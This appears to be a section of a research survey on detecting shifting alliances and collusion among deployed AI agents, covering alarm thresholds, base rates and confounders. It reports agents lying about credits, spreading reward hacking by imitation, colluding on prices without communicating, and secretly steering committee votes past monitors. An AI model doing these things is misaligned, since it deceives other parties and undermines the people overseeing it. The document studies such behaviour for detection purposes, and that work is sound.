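*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found that apparent group behaviour can also come from a few authors. Cha and Kim collected 202,213 Moltbook posts by 3,479 authors over 15 days in April and May 2026. Language models then coded 1,706 posts for claims about AI agents as a group, such as what "we agents" are owed. These claims appeared in 11.9 per cent of posts about legal and governance events and 3.0 per cent of posts about no particular event. A test that treated every post as independent gave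 a p-value of 0.0001.

But only 26 of the 227 authors in the comparison made any such claim, and two of them made 44 per cent of the total. One author made 46 per cent of the claims about legal events. The p-value rose to 0.11 when the analysis allowed for differences between authors. The coding was also uncertain, since a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 claims that the first had found. An operator who sees more talk of "us" should first count how many agents it comes from.

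Cha and Kim report that 13.1 per cent of the accounts in the same data, or about 456, were active on all 15 days. This is encouraging for detection because an analyst could follow those accounts without their arrivals and departures altering the network. Cha and Kim did not test whether the accounts kept the same partners, and one operator may run several of them.

### Declared relations in a simulated town

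In the simulated town of Akkil and colleagues, agents stated their relations directly, by calling a tool to label another agent as, for example, a collaborator, a rival or a best friend. The experiment had five worlds of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days from the same starting conditions. Four worlds each used one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Each world had 90 directed pairs, because A's label for B could differ from B's label for A. The Grok world, missing from the table below, lost all its agents within four days.

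| World | Agents alive at the end | Directed pairs ever labelled | Types of relation used, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 36% | 5 |
| Gemini | 10 | 48% | 9 |
| Mixed | 3 | 38% | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 1% | 1 |

In three of the worlds, agents labelled between a third and a half of the possible pairs. These figures include every pair that an agent ever labelled, so they do not show how long a relation lasted. The released logs of tool calls should make that easier to determine.

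Deaths would complicate analyzing the mixed world. When three of the ten agents are left, only six of the 90 directed pairs can still interact. Most relations there ended because an agent died, so a detector that reported a group's breakup might have detected only a fall in activity. The Claude and Gemini worlds kept all their agents and are better suited to a test of structure.

Agents' offers to each other were a poor guide to what they did, as were promises in Diplomacy. The Grok world alone contained about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. When Akkil and colleagues checked offers against the records of votes, proposals and credits, they could confirm only two completed trades across all five worlds. In one of them, the recipient later publicly returned the money.

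The mixed world also contained a small group that may have been real. On day 12, one of its two Claude agents published a statistical post that cited four earlier papers from inside the world, including one by the other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues describe the pair as a self-organised research programme. A network of citations could reveal such a group even if its members rarely exchanged messages. This is a single case from one representative run, so it is weak evidence of how common such groups are.

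### Coalition tags in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated grid world in which agents gather and exchange energy, send messages, reproduce and die. Agents can also leave written artifacts that outlast them, and later agents can read and change these. A group could therefore continue through its documents after all its founders had died, so anyone tracking groups in this world would have to decide when a group with new members is still the same group.

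A separate AI system, called the AI Anthropologist, reads the record without influencing the world. It annotates individual agents, tagging the coalitions they form and break, and analyses groups and artifacts separately. Across the experiments, the researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance, and trace differences between runs to particular innovations and ways of organising. These results show that organised groups can form under pressure for resources, but not how long such groups typically last.

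Anyone using the tags to score a detector would need to check them first. Akkil and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to search their logs for deception. It flagged 28 actions in the mixed world. An audit confirmed 12, rejected seven and could not settle the other nine. Some of the model's mistakes were true reports of theft or arson that it had classed as made up. The coalition tags could contain similar errors, for example if the AI Anthropologist mistook a proposal to cooperate for a coalition.

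### Coalitions with known members

Experiments can avoid uncertainty about group membership by assigning every agent to a recorded group. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 episodes in which language models stated which coalition they preferred to join. Each agent belonged to exactly one coalition at a time.

A coalition's value is the best member's score for each skill, averaged across skills, minus 0.15*k*^1.3 for the effort of coordinating *k* agents. The members share this value equally. In the paper's worked example, a coalition of two agents is worth 0.21, or 0.10 each, and adding a third lowers the total to 0.07, or 0.02 each. By the same formula, each of the three agents would get between 0.30 and 0.34 alone. The only stable arrangement in this example is therefore for every agent to work alone.

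Guo and colleagues called an outcome Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another coalition or work alone. They compared three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Nash-stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Structured reasoning about coalitions | 73.2% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% |

Nash stability concerns preferences at one moment, so the table does not show how long coalitions would last over weeks.

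The theory suggests one reason why alliances might shift. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. In their lower bound on the chance of a stable outcome, the main term is the probability of a consistent answer raised to the power of the number of close decisions. With 95 per cent consistency, that term is 0.74 for six close decisions and 0.60 for ten. This assumes the decisions are independent, which may be wrong for copies of one model.

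An agent that wavers in this way may seem to change sides although nothing about its situation has changed.

### Which records could serve as ground truth

To score a change detector, a researcher needs the true members of each group and the dates on which they changed. The information should also come from outside the ties that the detector uses. None of these records meets all the requirements:

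| Record | Evidence about groups | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Message content and 62 reversed deletions, under self-given names | Checking whether a method notices known relaying |
| Moltbook posts of Cha and Kim | No record of true groups, but about 456 accounts active every day | A realistic background for planted alliances |
| Town of Akkil and colleagues | Labels that agents gave each other through logged tool calls | Dating changes in small groups |
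| *TerraLingua* | Coalition tags by a language model | Dating changes, once people have checked a sample |
| Episodes of Guo and colleagues | Exact membership of every coalition | Testing whether a method recovers groups at one time |

The relations that agents declared in the study by Akkil and colleagues are the most promising data for establishing when alliances changed, because the agents declared them with a separate tool. A researcher could build the network from messages and credit transfers, without the declarations, and test whether a detector finds the declared changes. A match would still be hard to interpret, because the agents sometimes lied. In 18 confirmed cases in the Claude world, agents falsely told others that they had run out of credits.

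The researcher would also have to define what counts as an event. The agents of the Gemini world labelled 43 directed pairs in 15 days, or about three a day. If every new label counted as a change, every day might include one, and a detector that raised an alarm daily would score perfectly. A stricter rule could require three agents to label one another as collaborators or friends. Ten agents form 120 possible groups of three, so searching them all would add only 4.8 nats to the evidence needed for an alarm. But 15 daily snapshots are too few to set reliable limits. The researcher would need hourly snapshots, with an allowance for the town's cycle of day and night.

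Guo and colleagues' coalitions avoid the problem of insincerity because the researchers know which coalition each agent was assigned to. However, no agent belongs to more than one coalition, so the records cannot contain overlapping alliances like the one in the running example. A researcher could create changes with known dates by joining several episodes into one record, but these changes would be as artificial as those in a simulated network.

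### Alarms on live deployments

A search in December 2026 found no study that applied change-point or evolving-community methods to a live deployment of AI agents and scored the alarms against known changes. The search was limited and centred on Moltbook, so it could have missed such a study, and operators may have unpublished results.

Some existing work comes close to detecting shifting alliances among AI agents. Murtuza tested a record of real agents, but only after the incident and with one statistic for the whole period. Li and colleagues compared daily networks but followed leaders instead of groups. A study by Kulkarni and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, used language models to detect coalitions in Diplomacy from what the players wrote. This method needs no network, but the game has only seven players.

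Operators therefore have no measured detection delay or false-alarm rate for shifting alliances among deployed agents. The available figures come from calculations, simulated networks and records of other systems, mostly groups of people. False-alarm rates may be higher than these figures for agents that restart, share a model or run for only a few hours. An operator could start measuring delays and false alarms by running a detector without acting on its alarms, and having someone investigate each alarm and a random sample of days without alarms.

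## Deciding what an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the agents' ties have changed, but an operator still has to work out whether a shifting alliance caused the change. That judgment starts with how often alliances shift.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose alliances in a deployment shift twice a year and the detector catches 90 per cent of the shifts, which gives 1.8 true alarms a year. With an average run length of 100 days, it also raises 365/100, or about 3.7, false alarms a year. Only a third of its alarms are then true. With a run length of 1,000 days, 83 per cent are. The share also depends heavily on the number of real shifts:

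| Real shifts a year | True alarms, run length 100 | True alarms, run length 1,000 | True alarms, run length 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 12 | 75% | 97% | Over 99% |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the real event is when interpreting an alarm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, repeats an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, about 99 of every 100 people it flags are healthy. For the same reason, the study's own detector raised far more false alarms than the researchers expected.

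An operator rarely knows the true rate of shifts. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out a similar difficulty with computer intrusions, where defenders may have to estimate the rate of attacks they don't know about. Past inquiries improve the estimate, but slowly. Two confirmed shifts in a year are compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 true alarms a year. At a run length of 1,000 days, the share of alarms that are true could therefore be between 40 and 95 per cent.

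### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best run length depends on what inquiries and delays cost. Let *c* be the cost of one inquiry, *s* the number of shifts a year, and *k* the harm an undetected shift does each day. If *R* is the run length and *D* is the evidence per day in nats, the yearly cost that depends on the threshold is roughly

365*c*/*R* + *sk* ln(*R*)/*D*.

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. The total is lowest when

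*R* = 365*cD*/(*sk*).

The 16 allied pairs in the running example supply 5.2 nats a day. With two shifts a year, the best run length is about 950 days if a day of undetected alliance counts as much as one inquiry, and 95 days if it counts as much as ten. At 95 days, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false, but stricter limits would do more harm through delay than they saved in staff time. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* also recommends accepting extra false alarms for analysts to sift through rather than missing real attacks.

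The best run length is also shorter when the evidence is weak. An operator who watches only the total number of ties between teams A and B gets 0.42 nats of evidence a day, so the best run length is 77 days even when a day's delay is no worse than an inquiry. These figures are approximate because the formula for delay is unreliable for delays of a few days. They also hold only if staff investigate the tenth false alarm as carefully as the first.

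### Ordinary causes of a real change

So far, only chance has caused false alarms. But suppose that ten reassignments of work a year also change ties, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of those too. With two shifting alliances a year and a run length of 1,000 days, only 16 per cent of alarms would then concern an alliance. Increasing the run length to 10,000 days would raise this to just 17 per cent, because a stricter threshold doesn't distinguish an alliance from a reassignment. The operator has to investigate, and can begin with four checks:

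| Possible cause | What the log would show | Comparison that separates it from an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned work | New ties begin after an assignment and concern that task | Ties among the same agents on other tasks |
| A new model or prompt | A version or prompt changes just before the ties do | Ties of other agents with the same change |
| Restarts under new names | Old names stop as new ones start with similar partners | The same analysis with each agent's names merged |
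| A shared resource | The agents all start using one file or store | Ties with other users of that resource |

A joint task may explain only some of a group's new ties. In the running example, the 16 pairs have 48 ties in ten days of alliance, compared with eight in ten ordinary days. If about eight ties remain after the operator removes messages about the task, the task is enough to explain the increase. If 30 remain, it is not enough, because chance would rarely add more than eight ties to the usual eight.

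A model can change while its version number stays the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), researchers repeated an experiment a month later with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that had averaged 1.18 in May was zero in all eight runs in June. They conclude that the only plausible explanation is a silent model update. An operator can catch such changes by sending every model a fixed set of test questions each day and comparing the answers.

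Small changes to prompts can also change how agents interact. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that each agent's prompt described as its own workspace. Two of the agents needed each other's intermediate results, but no prompt mentioned other agents. One model's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt included an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 runs when it didn't. A second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same figures.

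Names can also mislead. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reports 3,103 user names in the record of the German wiki but estimates that only about 800 to 1,400 evaluation episodes produced them. An agent may also use several names deliberately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. The four identities would look like a group of loyal partners. In these cases, credentials and records of who runs each agent are better evidence than names.

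Agents that share a resource may be cooperating or may only appear to be in contact. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same label. One then read the other's number, decided it was wrong and submitted its own answer. A log of reads would have shown a tie, although neither agent helped the other. But the pair that needed each other's results did cooperate through the store, and both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with the same interface, no pair succeeded.

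Separating the stores shows whether the cooperation depended on the shared resource, but not whether the agents favoured one another. To test for favouritism, an operator has to compare group members with other users of the same resource. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua*, access to shared artifacts led to fewer and more cohesive communities, so a new shared store could make groups more cohesive across a whole deployment.

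### Imitation

Agents may also start behaving alike because they copy what they see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each contained one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

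The researcher assigned the ties, so the cheaters could not have sought each other out. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may still overstate the effect of imitation. If some networks had problems that were easier to cheat on, their agents would have had more cheating neighbours and also cheated more on their own. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, possibly in part because they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none cheated when the record was empty.

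Vaid's controlled comparisons are stronger evidence. When the team record contained one cheat marked as accepted, 96 per cent of agents using the main model cheated, compared with 44 per cent when it contained none. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, so the effect depends on the model.

If eight connected agents adopt the same forbidden shortcut in one week, each may have copied code it happened to read, though an operator could easily infer a plan. The best comparison is with agents outside the group that read the same code. If they adopt the shortcut just as often, exposure is enough to explain it. Evidence of an alliance would be behaviour that copying doesn't explain, such as members giving computing time to each other but refusing it to outsiders who had the same exposure to the code.

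### Why ties cannot separate influence from similarity

Agents in an ordinary log may have chosen partners similar to themselves. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observed ties and behaviour cannot then separate influence from similarity without further assumptions. Their example is two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because both seek thrills, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats such shared surroundings as a separate source of error.

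When similar agents tend to interact, they can appear to influence each other even if they don't. Suppose half the agents cheat half the time and the others never cheat. No agent influences another, but 90 per cent of ties join agents of the same kind. An agent whose partner has cheated will then cheat 45 per cent of the time, because the partner must be of the cheating kind and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being the same. If the partner has not cheated, the figure is 18 per cent.

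Knowing who cheated first doesn't solve the problem, since the partner's earlier cheating still reveals what kind of agent it is. Shalizi and Thomas showed that the direction of ties is also an unreliable guide. An operator needs to record the traits that affect the behaviour or the choice of partners. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because the operator can log their models, prompts and tools, but some relevant trait may still be missing. The operator can also compare an agent with others that have the same model and prompt but had no access to the suspected source. Assigning partners at random, where the work allows it, removes the effect of partner choice.

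Real incidents involve the same ambiguity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents that used an unsanctioned message board before the attack on Hugging Face were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The board may have persuaded them to misbehave, or it may have gathered agents already inclined to do so.

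Lütje withdrew a claim about influence on the German wiki for a related reason. In a log of page requests, 40.2 per cent of newcomers who adopted a coordination marker had earlier requested other pages containing one, compared with 31.7 per cent of those who did not. Lütje first interpreted this as transmission, but agents inclined to coordinate may also have chosen to read different pages from other agents. Both processes can occur in one network. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents first followed others who wrote in similar ways, and that influence between them became measurable only later, between weeks 33 and 48.

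### Coordination without messages

Ties also give no direct evidence of purpose or harm, and agents can coordinate without any ties. In the standard example, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs never communicated, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

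Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The evidence of collusion is that the programs punish undercutting, which makes it unprofitable.

Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reached high prices quickly when told only to maximise long-term profit. In the 2026 version of the paper, the result also held for GPT-5.2. When the researchers replaced an agent's recent reasoning with text that advised against price wars, its prices rose. Such an experiment gives some evidence of why an agent acts as it does, which a network of ties cannot provide.

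Later studies show that the outcome depends on the agents and how their operators deploy them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers for 200 rounds without communication. Sellers using a small Claude model gained 79 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, although their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so high prices do not necessarily mean successful coordination. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to raise the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which undercut it slightly. An operator who looked for the agent that profited most would therefore miss the one that led the price up.

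In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and updated less often moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

An ordinary price record may contain no price cuts, so an operator can test for punishment by making one seller cut its price in a copy of the market and watching how the others respond. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) goes further by working out what fixed pricing programs would do after every possible recent set of prices. In collusive programs, many of the resulting price paths pass through a low-price punishment before prices recover. Three measures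 of this pattern had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with how collusive the profits were. The tests used simple learning programs, so the measures may not work as well for language models.

### Honest groups that look like colluders

Honest groups can produce the same ties as colluders. Mohsin and Rahman included both kinds of group in their simulated committees. Some agents received a private channel and an instruction to secretly push the committee towards the worse of two options. Others received the same kind of channel and a private instruction with an honest motive.

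One type of monitor flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a published monitor of this type, it flagged 88 per cent of colluders but also 76 per cent of honest coordinators. If honest coordination were nine times as common as collusion, a flag would raise the probability of collusion from 10 to only 11 per cent.

The outcome was much more informative. All the specially instructed agents voted for the worse option in 41 per cent of the collusion episodes and 2 per cent of the honest ones. If the initial probability of collusion were again 10 per cent, such a vote would raise it to about 69 per cent. But most attempts at collusion failed, so an operator who judged only by outcomes would miss them. Monitoring public messages would also be insufficient, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before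 the vote.

Before calling the group collusive, an operator should therefore read its private messages, where the log contains them, and check what it did and whom it harmed. Acting on the ties alone could also do harm. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that overly aggressive penalties for coordination may make agents too cautious to cooperate on legitimate work.
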